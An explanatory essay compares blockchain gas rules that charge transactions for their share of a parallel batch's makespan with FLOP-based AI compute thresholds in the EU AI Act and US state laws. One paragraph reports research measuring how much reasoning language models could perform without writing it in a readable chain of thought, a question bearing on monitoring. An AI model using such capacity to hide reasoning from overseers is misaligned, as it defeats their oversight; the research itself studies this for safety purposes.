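# Metering parallel compute by makespan, compared with counting FLOP in AI compute thresholds

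## Work, critical path and makespan: what a compute meter can count

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, above which a law places extra duties on the developer or presumes that the model carries serious risk. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. The count does not depend on how many chips shared the arithmetic or how long they took.

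Recent research on blockchains has produced a meter that charges each transaction for a share of the time a parallel machine needs to finish a whole batch. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep up to date by running the same transactions, and users pay for the load their transactions cause. Under this meter, a transaction that runs easily alongside others can cost less than an equally large one that delays them. AI training is parallel computing on a very large scale, so a regulator might learn something from such a meter that a total FLOP count leaves out.

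### Operations, speed and chip-hours

A training job of 10²⁵ operations could run on different numbers of Nvidia A100s, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the A100's speed at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per chip in a week. At that speed, the job would take about 371 days on 1,000 chips, 37 days on 10,000, and under four days on 100,000. Going from 1,000 chips to 100,000 cuts the duration a hundredfold but leaves the total at 10²⁵ operations. Real clusters are slower than this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

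FLOP (floating-point operations) measures an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the speed as FLOPS, which differs from FLOP by only one letter. That white paper treats the amount as a proxy for what a model may be able to do, and the speed as a sign of what a cluster could train. Training compute, the quantity in the AI Act, is the total FLOP used to train the model.

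A third measure is the accelerator-hour, one AI chip occupied for one hour. Computing centres bill this way. NERSC, a supercomputing centre in the United States, multiplies the hours a job ran by the number of nodes (the separate computers inside the machine) it used, then by one factor for priority and another for the type of machine. NCAR, the American atmospheric research centre, counts GPU-hours as processors requested times the duration of the job, with a factor of 0.7 for users willing to wait and 1.5 for users who want their jobs run sooner. In Finland, CSC's *How is the computing time calculated?* gives the example of a user who requests four processor cores for 24 hours and whose job ends after two. CSC charges the project for eight core-hours, since other users can have the cores once the job has ended. For GPU jobs, CSC charges by the number of chips reserved.

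All these bills are for occupying chips, even when the chips do nothing. When NCAR switched its shared machines from counting processor time to counting elapsed time, its *Daily Bulletin* explained that jobs would be charged more than before if they left cores idle and unavailable to anyone else.

Converting accelerator-hours into FLOP therefore requires knowing the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that the computation achieves. The 10²⁵ FLOP job takes 8.9 million A100-hours at full speed and about 22 million at 40% utilisation. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes identity checks on large cloud customers, and argues that a provider can easily work out a customer's total FLOP because cloud companies bill chips by the hour. This seems a little harder than the paper suggests, because hours multiplied by peak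 speed give only a ceiling on the customer's FLOP, and the provider has to know or guess the utilisation to get the actual figure. The ceiling is still useful for identifying customers who cannot have crossed a threshold.

### Work and critical path

Computer science has its own pair of terms for the size of a parallel job. The work, *W*, is the sum of all the computation in it, regardless of what runs at the same time. The critical path, *D*, is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Princeton University's *Scheduling Parallel Computations* calls this chain the span, and describes it as the time the job would take on a machine with infinitely many processors. (Other authors say "depth", hence the *D*.)

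Training compute is a measure of work in this sense, with the FLOP as its unit.

A computation's work can be much larger than its critical path. Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions whatever the method. With a running total, each addition needs the result of the one before, so the critical path is 1,023 additions long. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the 512 results in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of additions but finishes in ten rounds, so the critical path is about a hundredth as long.

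Two rules give the work and the critical path of any job put together from smaller ones, *A* and *B*:

- If *B* has to wait for *A*, the work is *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*) and the critical path is *D*(*A*) + *D*(*B*).
- If *A* and *B* can run side by side, the work is again *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*), but the critical path is the larger of *D*(*A*) and *D*(*B*).

The work of two parts of a job always adds. Their critical paths add if the parts run in series, but if they run in parallel, the combined critical path is the longer of the two. Course notes from NYU add 1 to both parallel formulas to account for splitting the job in two. Each split adds a little work, so a job cut into very small pieces can end up with noticeably more work than it started with.

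Here is a small job to try the rules on. It has six tasks, with durations in hours on one processor:

- *a* (2 hours) has to come first.
- *b* (6 hours), *c* (4), *d* (4) and *e* (2) each need the result of *a*, and do not depend on each other.
- *f* (2 hours) needs the results of *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*.

The four middle tasks can run in parallel, so together they have 6 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 16 hours of work but a critical path of only 6 hours. Task *a* runs before them and task *f* after them, so the whole job has *W* = 2 + 16 + 2 = 20 hours and *D* = 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 hours. The critical path runs through *a*, *b* and *f*.

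A hundred independent copies of this job contain 2,000 hours of work in total, but their critical path is still 10 hours. The critical path alone therefore doesn't show how big a computation is, which is what AI thresholds are meant to measure.

### How long a job takes on *p* processors

Work and critical path together pin down the running time surprisingly well. Suppose there are *p* identical processors and no delays in communication, and write *T* for the time from start to finish. Then

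max(*W*/*p*, *D*) ≤ *T* ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*.

The lower bound holds for any schedule. In an hour, *p* processors can do at most *p* hours of work, so they need at least *W*/*p* hours to finish. Adding processors also can't shorten a chain in which each step has to wait for the one before it.

The upper bound assumes a greedy scheduler, one that never leaves a processor idle while a task is ready to run. Chen (2025) gives a short proof in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture at MIT, by dividing the run into steps of one time unit. A step in which all *p* processors are busy completes *p* units of work, so there can be at most *W*/*p* such steps. In every other step at least one processor is idle, which under a greedy scheduler means that every ready task is already running. Such a step shortens the longest remaining chain by one unit, so there can be at most *D* of them. Adding the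 two counts gives the bound, *W*/*p* + *D*.

It also follows that a greedy schedule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible one, because the best possible time is at least *W*/*p* and at least *D*.

For the six-task job the numbers come out like this:

| Processors | Lower bound (hours) | Best achievable time (hours) | Upper bound (hours) | Processor-hours occupied | Work (hours) |
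|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 100 | 20 |

With two processors, one runs *b* and *e* while the other runs *c* and *d*, which keeps both busy for exactly eight hours. *a* and *f* add two hours each, during which the second processor is idle, so the job takes 12 hours. A third processor reduces the time to ten hours, the length of the critical path. Adding more processors beyond that raises the cost without shortening the job. On ten processors, the job occupies 100 processor-hours to do 20 hours of work.

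The ratio *W*/*D*, which Chen and the Princeton notes both call the parallelism, is the largest speed-up that any number of processors can give. Here it is 2. Chen's rule of thumb is to have about ten times as much parallelism as processors. If *W*/*D* is 10*p*, then *D* is a tenth of *W*/*p*, and by the upper bound a greedy schedule takes at most 10% longer than a perfectly even division of the work. The duration is then close to *W*/*p*, so a regulator can estimate it from the work and the number of processors. The critical path starts to matter once *p* gets near *W*/*D*.

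### Makespan depends on the schedule

The makespan is the time from the start of a batch of jobs to the end of the last one, on a given machine and with a given schedule. For the six-task job on two processors, the makespan is 12 hours with a sensible scheduler, but 14 hours with one that starts *c* and *d* before *b* and *e*. Both schedules follow the greedy rule, and the work and the critical path are the same in both.

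*PSTM Transaction Scheduler Verification Based on CSP and Testing* (Popovic, Popovic and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from database-like software. Two workers share five transactions, one lasting 50 milliseconds and four lasting 10 each. Assigning the transactions to the workers in turn puts the long one and two short ones on the same worker, for a makespan of 70 milliseconds. Giving the long one a worker to itself reduces the makespan to 50. If all five transactions need to change the same piece of data, they cannot overlap, and the best makespan is 90. The total work is 90 milliseconds in every case.

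Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied machines that work through a priority list, with each free processor taking the first ready task on the list. In one example, three processors finish seven tasks in 5 time units with one list and in 3 with another. Graham also showed that shortening the tasks, removing some of the dependencies between them or adding processors can each make the whole set finish later. Going from *n* processors to a larger number *n*′ can multiply the time by up to 1 + (*n* − 1)/*n*′, so a machine that grows from 10 processors to 20 could, in a contrived case, take 45% longer. A better list removes the slowdown, but a makespan meter measures the time taken under whatever schedule the machine followed.

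The measures differ mainly in what they depend on. Work and critical path depend only on the computation, so one can calculate them from the list of tasks and their dependencies. Makespan depends on the particular set of jobs, the machine and the order in which the jobs run. Accelerator-hours fall in between, since they depend on the machine and on how well the job fills it, but usually not on what else is running.

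### What the two meters are for

A compute threshold is meant to identify models that are likely to be highly capable, early enough for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter" and recommend choosing safety measures based on tests of the model itself. Gas, by contrast, is used to ration the limited capacity of a shared machine. It is the unit in which a blockchain measures a transaction's load before applying a price. On the Ethereum blockchain, gas for computation stands in for the time a transaction would take on a single processor. Two transactions that would take equal time on one processor use equal gas, even if one of them locks data that half the other users are waiting for.

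In *Transaction Fee Market Design for Parallel Execution*, Acilan, Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) try to fix this for blockchains that run transactions in parallel. In the version they presented at a financial technology conference later that year, one of the two candidates they consider strongest is a rule that derives each transaction's gas from the schedule of the whole batch. *Perils of Parallelism* (Wadhwa, Yaish and colleagues, 2026) examines how users and operators could cheat such blockchain fee rules with fake transactions.

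No AI law uses a makespan meter, and nobody seems to have proposed one. One search of preprints and one of the wider web, both in December 2026, found no published suggestion that an AI threshold should use makespan. Two searches are weak evidence, but broader comparisons support the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler rate eleven possible measures for AI regulation, from the number of parameters to the number of users, and include neither makespan nor the duration of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set thresholds, in FLOP, FLOP/s or numbers of chips.

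AI safety researchers have used the critical path, though for a purpose other than metering compute. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of operations that a language model can perform between one piece of readable text and the next, to find out how much step-by-step reasoning the model could do without writing any of it down. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 steps for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high because most of its extra arithmetic runs in parallel.

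## How a gas meter charges a job for its share of the makespan

A blockchain handles transactions in blocks. Acilan and colleagues assume that a computer finishes one block before starting the next, so each block is a batch with its own makespan. They compare seven rules for charging the transactions in a batch, five of which start from the makespan.

A rule of this kind, called a gas computation mechanism, takes all the transactions in a block and gives each one an amount of gas. A separate mechanism sets the price per unit, *p*, so a transaction that uses *g* units costs *g* × *p*. On Ethereum, the price includes a base fee that rises and falls with demand. The seven rules differ only in how they calculate *g*.

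### Locks, threads and a batch of four jobs

The model describes a job by *t*, the time it would take on a single thread, and *K*, a set of storage keys. A thread is one stream of instructions that a processor can run alongside others. A storage key labels one item of data, such as an account balance.

A job locks all its keys when it starts and releases them when it ends, even if it needs some of them only for a moment. Two jobs with a key in common therefore can't overlap, but either can go first. This is looser than the six-task job in the previous section, where *a* always had to come before *b*. (Transactions in a real block do have an order, and users often compete for the early places. The model leaves this out and treats a block as a set.)

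A machine with *n* threads runs at most *n* jobs at once, and a job stays on its thread until it ends. For a given scheduler, *v*(*T*) is the makespan of the batch *T*.

These times are calculated, not measured with a clock. Computers in the network differ in speed, so Ethereum assigns each kind of operation a fixed amount of computational effort and uses the sum over a transaction's operations in place of its running time. A makespan built from these times is also calculated, so fast and slow computers can both check it.

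The paper illustrates the model with four jobs:

- Job 1 takes 2 units of time and locks seven keys, *k*₂ to *k*₈.
- Job 2 takes 4 units and locks *k*₂ and *k*₃.
- Job 3 takes 5 units and locks *k*₄, *k*₅ and *k*₆.
- Job 4 takes 2 units and locks *k*₇ and *k*₈.

Job 1 shares a key with each of the others, so it has to run alone. The other three share no keys. On three threads, they run side by side and finish when job 3 does, after 5 units, so the makespan is 2 + 5 = 7. On two threads, the best plan runs job 3 on one thread and jobs 2 and 4 in turn on the other, which takes 6 units, so the makespan is 2 + 6 = 8. The total work is 13 units either way, and Ethereum's current rule charges for that total because it sets each job's gas equal to *t*.

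### Charging for the time a job adds

One way to charge job *j* for delay is to measure how much sooner the batch *T* would finish without it. The charge would be *v*(*T*) − *v*(*T* without *j*), where *v* is the makespan.

The rule charges each job the time its removal saves. On three threads, removing job 1 saves 2 units. Removing job 3 saves only 1, because job 2 still needs 4. Removing job 2 or job 4 saves nothing, because job 3 still needs 5. The four charges sum to 3, although the machine was busy for 7 units. Jobs 2, 3 and 4 together account for 5 units of the makespan, but the rule charges them only 1 in total. If job 2 also took 5 units, removing job 3 would save nothing, and only job 1 would be charged.

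The trouble is that each job hides behind the others. Acilan and colleagues get around this by measuring what a job adds to smaller batches as well as to the full one. Their version of the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint cost, works like this:

1. Put the *m* jobs of the batch in a random order.
2. Start with an empty batch and add the jobs one at a time in that order.
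3. Each time, note how much the makespan grows.
4. Charge each job the average growth it causes, taken over all possible orders.

As a formula, with *P* for the jobs that come before *j* in a given order,

gas(*j*) = (1/*m*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* with *j*) − *v*(*P*)], summed over all *m*! orders.

In each order, the makespan grows from zero to *v*(*T*), so the jobs' additions sum to *v*(*T*), and so do their averages across orders. In the example, job 1 adds 2 wherever it comes, because it never overlaps with another job. Job 4 adds 2 if it comes before both job 2 and job 3, which happens in a third of the orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so its charge is 2/3. Cloud computing researchers have used the Shapley value similarly, to split costs among jobs that share a machine.

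The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, averages over sets of jobs instead of orders:

gas(*j*) = (1/2ᵐ⁻¹) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)], summed over every set *S* of the other jobs.

It is a little simpler, but the charges no longer have to sum to the makespan. In the four-job example they come to 6.5.

### Simpler rules

The time-proportional makespan rule doesn't ask what each job adds. It divides the makespan in proportion to the jobs' times:

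gas(*j*) = *v*(*T*) × *t*(*j*) / (sum of *t* over all jobs in *T*).

The equally-split makespan rule is simpler still, and charges every job *v*(*T*)/*m*. (The paper also has an "exponentially-split" rule, *v*(*T*)/3ᵐ, which it calls pathological and includes because of an odd combination of properties.)

The weighted-area rule leaves the makespan out and charges for locks:

gas(*j*) = *t*(*j*) × (1 + sum of *w*ₖ over the keys *k* in *K*).

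Here *w*ₖ is a weight for each key, which could be higher for keys in heavy demand. If every weight is 1, the charge is the job's time multiplied by one more than its number of keys. A job that holds six keys for 6 units blocks other jobs from all six for that time, even if it uses each for just 1 unit, so it is charged 6 × 7 = 42. Six separate jobs, each holding one key for 1 unit, would be charged 2 each, or 12 in total. Because of the 1 in the formula, a job is still charged for its thread when no other job needs its keys.

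This is what each rule charges for the four jobs on three threads:

| Rule | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (*t*) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Weighted area, all weights 1 | 16 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 54 |
| Time saved by removal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley | 2 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Banzhaf | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Time-proportional | 1.08 | 2.15 | 2.69 | 1.08 | 7 |
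| Equal split | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 7 |

On two threads the makespan is 8, and the time-proportional charges rise to 1.23, 2.46, 3.08 and 1.23. The weighted-area charges stay the same because they don't depend on the machine.

The weighted-area total of 54 is only loosely related to a duration. Without the 1 in the formula, the areas (time multiplied by keys) are 14, 8, 15 and 4, which add up to 41. Dividing 41 by the seven keys in use gives about 5.9, and the makespan can't be shorter than that because no key can serve two jobs at once.

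Perhaps surprisingly, the time-proportional rule charges 1.08 each for jobs 1 and 4, which both take 2 units, although job 1 delays the whole batch and job 4 delays nothing. The rule multiplies every job's time by the same factor, here 7/13. Within one block it therefore ranks jobs exactly as Ethereum's current rule does, and only the amount of gas per unit of time varies from block to block.

That gives senders only a weak incentive to lock fewer keys. If job 4 locked all seven keys instead of two, it would have to run alone, and the makespan would rise from 7 to 9. Job 4's time-proportional charge would rise from 1.08 to 1.38, so its sender would pay for 0.31 of the 2 extra units and the other three users would pay for the remaining 1.69. In a large block, a job with 1% of the total work would pay for 1% of any delay it caused. The Shapley rule would raise job 4's charge from 0.67 to 2,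 and the weighted-area rule would raise it from 6 to 16.

The time-proportional rule does get a block's total gas right. A block of jobs that run well in parallel uses less gas than a block of equally long jobs that queue for the same key, so limiting the gas per block also limits the time the block takes. Whoever assembles the block could then fit in more transactions by choosing ones that don't conflict.

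### Nine properties

Acilan and colleagues test the rules against nine desirable properties. Some protect against manipulation, some relate the charge to the schedule, and the last two are practical.

| Property | What it requires | Rules that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key monotonicity | Locking more keys never lowers a job's charge | None |
| Time monotonicity | Taking longer never lowers a job's charge | None |
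| Storage key-time monotonicity | Doing both never lowers a job's charge | None |
| Set inclusion | Adding jobs to a group never lowers the group's total charge | Shapley, Banzhaf, exponential split |
| Transaction bundling | Merging two jobs into one never lowers their total charge | Shapley, equal split |
| Scheduling monotonicity | If swapping one job for another lengthens the makespan, the new job costs at least as much as the old one | Current, weighted area, Shapley, Banzhaf, time-proportional |
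| Efficiency | The charges sum to the makespan | Current, weighted area, Banzhaf, exponential split |
| Easy gas estimation | A job's charge doesn't depend on the rest of the batch | Shapley, Banzhaf, time-proportional, equal split, exponential split |
| Polynomial-time computability | A computer can work out the charge in a time that grows only polynomially with the batch | Shapley and Banzhaf in general, and the other makespan rules if the makespan itself is hard to compute |

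Without the monotonicity properties, users could save money by padding a transaction with useless instructions or by locking keys they don't need. The third property follows from the first two, since one can enlarge a job in two steps, first adding keys and then increasing its time.

Set inclusion and bundling are about collusion. Suppose a block has one job on key *k*₁ and two on *k*₂, all 1 unit long. The Shapley rule charges the two jobs on *k*₂ 5/6 each, or 1.67 together. If their senders add a dummy job on *k*₁, their total charge drops to 1.5, even though they now have three jobs. Wadhwa, Yaish and colleagues worry about this sort of fake transaction. The senders could also reduce their charge to 1.5 by merging their two original jobs into a single job of 2 units.

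A merged job should cost more than its parts did separately, because it locks the keys of both for the whole combined time, which makes it harder to schedule. Under equal split, merging can make it cost less. Three 1-unit jobs on the same key cost 1 each, but if two of them merge, the two remaining jobs split the makespan of 3, so the merged job costs 1.5 instead of 2. Under the exponential split, users can instead lower their total charge by adding jobs, because each extra job divides everyone's charge by three. A user with one 1-unit job who adds another on a different key sees their total fall from 1/3 to 2/9.

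"Efficiency", a term from game theory, means here that the gas in a block adds up to the time the block takes. It has nothing to do with avoiding waste.

### Why no rule has all nine

Users would like to know a transaction's gas before they send it, but Acilan and colleagues prove that no rule can both make this possible and make the charges sum to the makespan.

No rule can charge each job the same amount whatever else is in its block and also make the charges in every block sum to the makespan. A job that takes time *t* has a makespan of *t* when it is alone in its block, so such a rule would have to charge it *t* there, and therefore in every block. But on a machine with two threads, two 1-unit jobs with different keys run side by side and finish after 1 unit, while their charges sum to 2.

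The same paper proves a similar conflict between charges known in advance and scheduling monotonicity. Suppose job *a* locks a key *k* and job *b* doesn't. Each is placed in turn in a block with one other job, which uses only *k* and takes longer than *b*. Job *a* has to queue and lengthens the makespan, while *b* runs alongside the other job without lengthening it. The charge for *a* must therefore be at least the charge for *b*, and since charges ignore the rest of the block, this holds in every block. If *b* also locks a key that *a* doesn't, the same argument with the jobs swapped shows that the two charges are equal. Any two jobs can be compared with a third that uses only a key neither of them locks. The third job's charge must equal each of theirs, so all jobs are charged the same. The only price known in advance that satisfies scheduling monotonicity is therefore a flat fee per transaction,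 which doesn't measure how much a job uses.

Under the time-proportional rule, a job's sender can't know the exact charge in advance but can know its range. The makespan lies between total work divided by *n* and total work, unless the scheduler leaves every thread idle at some point. The charge for a job that takes time *t* therefore lies between *t*/*n* and *t*. On three threads, the charge for job 2 would be between 1.33 and 4, so its sender could budget for 4.

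Neither proof rules out a rule that has every property except easy gas estimation, but none of the seven manages it. Time-proportional charging comes close, and fails only scheduling monotonicity (leaving aside how hard the makespan is to compute). The counterexample is small. A block contains a 1-unit job on *k*₁ and a 3-unit job on *k*₂, and there is room for one more job:

| Job added | Makespan | Shapley charge | Banzhaf charge | Time-proportional charge |
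|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units on *k*₁ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 unit on *k*₂ | 4 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The 2-unit job fits into the slack on *k*₁ and delays nothing. The 1-unit job joins the queue for *k*₂ and adds one unit to the makespan, yet all three rules charge less for it than for the 2-unit job. The time-proportional rule does so because its charge depends mostly on a job's length. Shapley and Banzhaf are designed to measure added time, but they average over smaller batches, in which the 2-unit job often does add time.

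The paper recommends two rules. Among the rules that price a job in isolation, it favours weighted area, because the gas is known in advance and Ethereum could keep its existing fee mechanism unchanged. Among the rules that take the whole block into account, it favours time-proportional charging. In an earlier version, Acilan and colleagues recommended only weighted area and left open how to set the weights. They mentioned the possibility of adjusting each key's weight with demand, as Ethereum already does with its base fee.

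### The schedule behind the charge

All five makespan rules need a value for *v*(*T*), and the shortest possible makespan is hard to find even in the simplest case, where every job is 1 unit long and threads are unlimited. In that case, a batch can finish in three units exactly when its jobs can be coloured with three colours so that no two conflicting jobs share a colour. Each colour represents a time slot. Any network of points and lines can appear as a batch, with a job for each point and a shared key for each line, so finding the shortest makespan is at least as hard as three-colouring a network. Three-colouring is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

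The Shapley rule makes the calculation much harder, because it also requires the makespans of smaller batches. A block of 100 jobs contains about 10³⁰ smaller batches. In general, computing Shapley values is at least as hard as any NP problem, and no deterministic polynomial-time method can get within a constant factor unless P equals NP. Acilan and colleagues haven't proved that these results hold for makespans, though they expect them to. Averaging over a random sample of orders would be quicker, but each user's charge would then depend partly on which orders were sampled.

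In practice, *v*(*T*) would come from a simple scheduler that works down a list. The computers checking a block have to agree on the charges, so the protocol would presumably have to prescribe the same scheduler and number of threads for every computer, whatever its hardware.

A simple scheduler can take much longer than the best one. The previous section's guarantee, that a greedy schedule takes at most twice the shortest time, relied on a fixed order of dependencies and doesn't hold for locks. For example, there might be five red jobs and five blue jobs, each 1 unit long, where every red job conflicts with every blue job except its own partner. On five threads, running all the reds and then all the blues takes 2 units. A greedy scheduler whose list goes pair by pair starts with the first red job and its partner. Every other job conflicts with one of those two, so only one pair can run at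 a time and the schedule takes 5 units.

There is a worse problem. The paper's favourable results hold for any scheduler that meets four conditions:

- An empty batch takes no time.
- Adding a job never shortens the makespan.
- Making a job longer, or giving it more keys, never shortens the makespan.
- Merging two jobs into one never shortens the makespan.

The optimal scheduler meets all four, but simple schedulers may not. In Graham's anomalies, described in the previous section, a machine working through a priority list finishes later after it gains a processor or has some of its work removed.

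Locks can also make a batch take longer when a job is removed. For example, three threads might run five 1-unit jobs, *A* to *E*, in the priority order *E*, *A*, *D*, *B*, *C*, where each job conflicts only with its neighbours in the alphabet. *E* and *A* start first, and *C* starts with them because *D* has to wait for *E* and *B* has to wait for *A*. *B* and *D* run next, so the batch takes 2 units. When *E* is removed, the threads start *A* and *D*, which block *B* and *C*. *B* runs next, *C* has to wait for it, and the batch takes 3 units.

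Under the time-proportional rule, somebody who sends *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* would pay 3 units of gas for the four jobs alone, but 2 if they add *E* as a dummy. The rule is supposed to have the set inclusion property, which forbids lowering the total charge by adding a job, but the proof assumes that adding a job never shortens the makespan. A blockchain using the rule would therefore need a fast scheduler without such anomalies. Running the jobs one at a time would avoid them, but the makespan would then equal the total work, so the meter would again measure total work.

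### What Ethereum, Sui and Solana do in 2026

Ethereum still charges for computational effort alone. Its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, is meant to make parallel execution possible. One obstacle has been that the data a transaction will access isn't known in advance. Users can already declare this data, but they do so for under 2% of transactions, according to a study by Heimbach and colleagues that Acilan and colleagues cite. Another study by the same group found that Ethereum's transactions could run about five times faster in parallel if the accesses were known beforehand.

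*EIP-7928* (Wahrstätter, Feist and colleagues, 2025) proposes to solve this with a block-level access list. Every block would come with a list of the accounts and storage locations its transactions touched, along with the resulting new values. A computer checking the block would execute it, build its own list, and reject the block if the two lists differed. Users wouldn't have to declare anything.

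The list can hold one item per 2,000 gas of the block's gas limit. Beiko (2026), in *Soldøgn Interop Recap*, reports that developers have agreed on a limit of at least 200 million gas after the upgrade, which would allow 100,000 items. A transaction uses at least 2,100 gas to add an item, so transactions could add at most about 95,000. The rest are for items that the protocol adds.

At the start of December 2026, the proposal was in "Last Call", the final review before it becomes a standard, although the comment deadline had passed on 1 November. Developers plan to activate the upgrade on Hoodi, a public test network, on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Ethereum's own page on the upgrade, *Glamsterdam*, had earlier listed 27 October. The main network has no activation date yet.

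The access list supplies most, but not all, of the data that a makespan meter needs. It links each write to the transaction that made it but records reads only for the whole block, so one can't always tell from the list which transactions conflicted. Wahrstätter and colleagues also add no surcharge for accessing a contested key.

It's not clear that Ethereum would need such a meter for checking blocks. Since the list contains the value that each transaction wrote, a computer can start a later transaction from the listed value without waiting for the earlier one to finish, then check the results against the list. Conflicts therefore add little time to checking. The block's builder has no list to start from and still has to handle conflicts.

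The amount of conflict varies a lot between blocks. In a discussion on the developers' forum Ethereum Magicians, also titled *EIP-7928*, a participant reports an initial analysis in which, on average, 60–80% of a block's transactions were completely independent of each other. A small number of blocks had long critical paths, especially near the start of the block, where traders compete to go first. A charge for conflicts would mostly fall on those blocks.

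Sui and Solana already run transactions in parallel, and both typically know in advance which data a transaction may touch. They handle congestion with auctions in which users bid for access to contested keys and pay what they bid. Acilan and colleagues object that bidding in these auctions takes a lot of skill, because users have to guess what others will bid and have a reason to bid less than the access is worth to them.

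Solana also limits the computation in each block, measured in compute units, both in total and across the transactions that write to any one account. The total limit caps work. The per-account limit caps the queue for the most contested account, which extra threads can't shorten. It doesn't limit chains of dependent transactions that pass from one account to another, so it is only a rough cap on the critical path.

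On 29 July 2026, Solana raised the cap on a block's total from 60 million to 100 million compute units. Since July 2025, 11.2% of blocks had come close to the old cap, using 56 million units or more. The network has since cut the time between blocks from 400 milliseconds to 200. Solana Compass, a site that follows the network, reports that the cap shrank to 87.5 million when the interval first fell to 350 milliseconds, which kept capacity per second the same. If the cap kept shrinking in proportion, it would now be 50 million.

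Sources differ on the current per-account cap. Solana's page on the July change lists it as 12 million units both before and after the change. Solana Compass says that another change had replaced the fixed number with 40% of the block's total, which would have made the cap 40 million units when the total was 100 million.

The difference affects the makespan. With four threads, a full block of 100 million units takes at least as long as 25 million units on one thread. A queue of 12 million for one account can fit within that time, but a queue of 40 million can't, and would make the block take at least 60% longer. Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, says in its notes on a software release that a higher per-account cap lets busy accounts do more in each block but may lengthen the worst case, in which transactions have to run one after another. Helius also mentions a proposal to remove the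 cap on total compute, which developers will probably take up again after the upcoming Alpenglow upgrade.

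## How AI rules count training FLOP

Solana's network rejects any block whose total computation exceeds a cap. The compute thresholds in AI laws also apply to a total, but developers are allowed to exceed them and take on extra duties when they do.

### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
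| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, a model with "high impact capabilities" has systemic risk, and the law presumes such capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

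Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

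Since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law.

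Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the cumulative amount as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Providers may estimate their FLOP with either of the two methods described below, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

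California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they release one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act replaced the cost test with a revenue test like California's.

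Both states took the 10²⁶ figure from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Two formulas

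Developers don't count the operations in a training run one by one. They estimate the total. The hardware method starts from the machine:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation.

The parameter method starts from the model:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

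For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, the formula includes only the active parameters. It also leaves out the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, because they add little compute unless the texts are very long.

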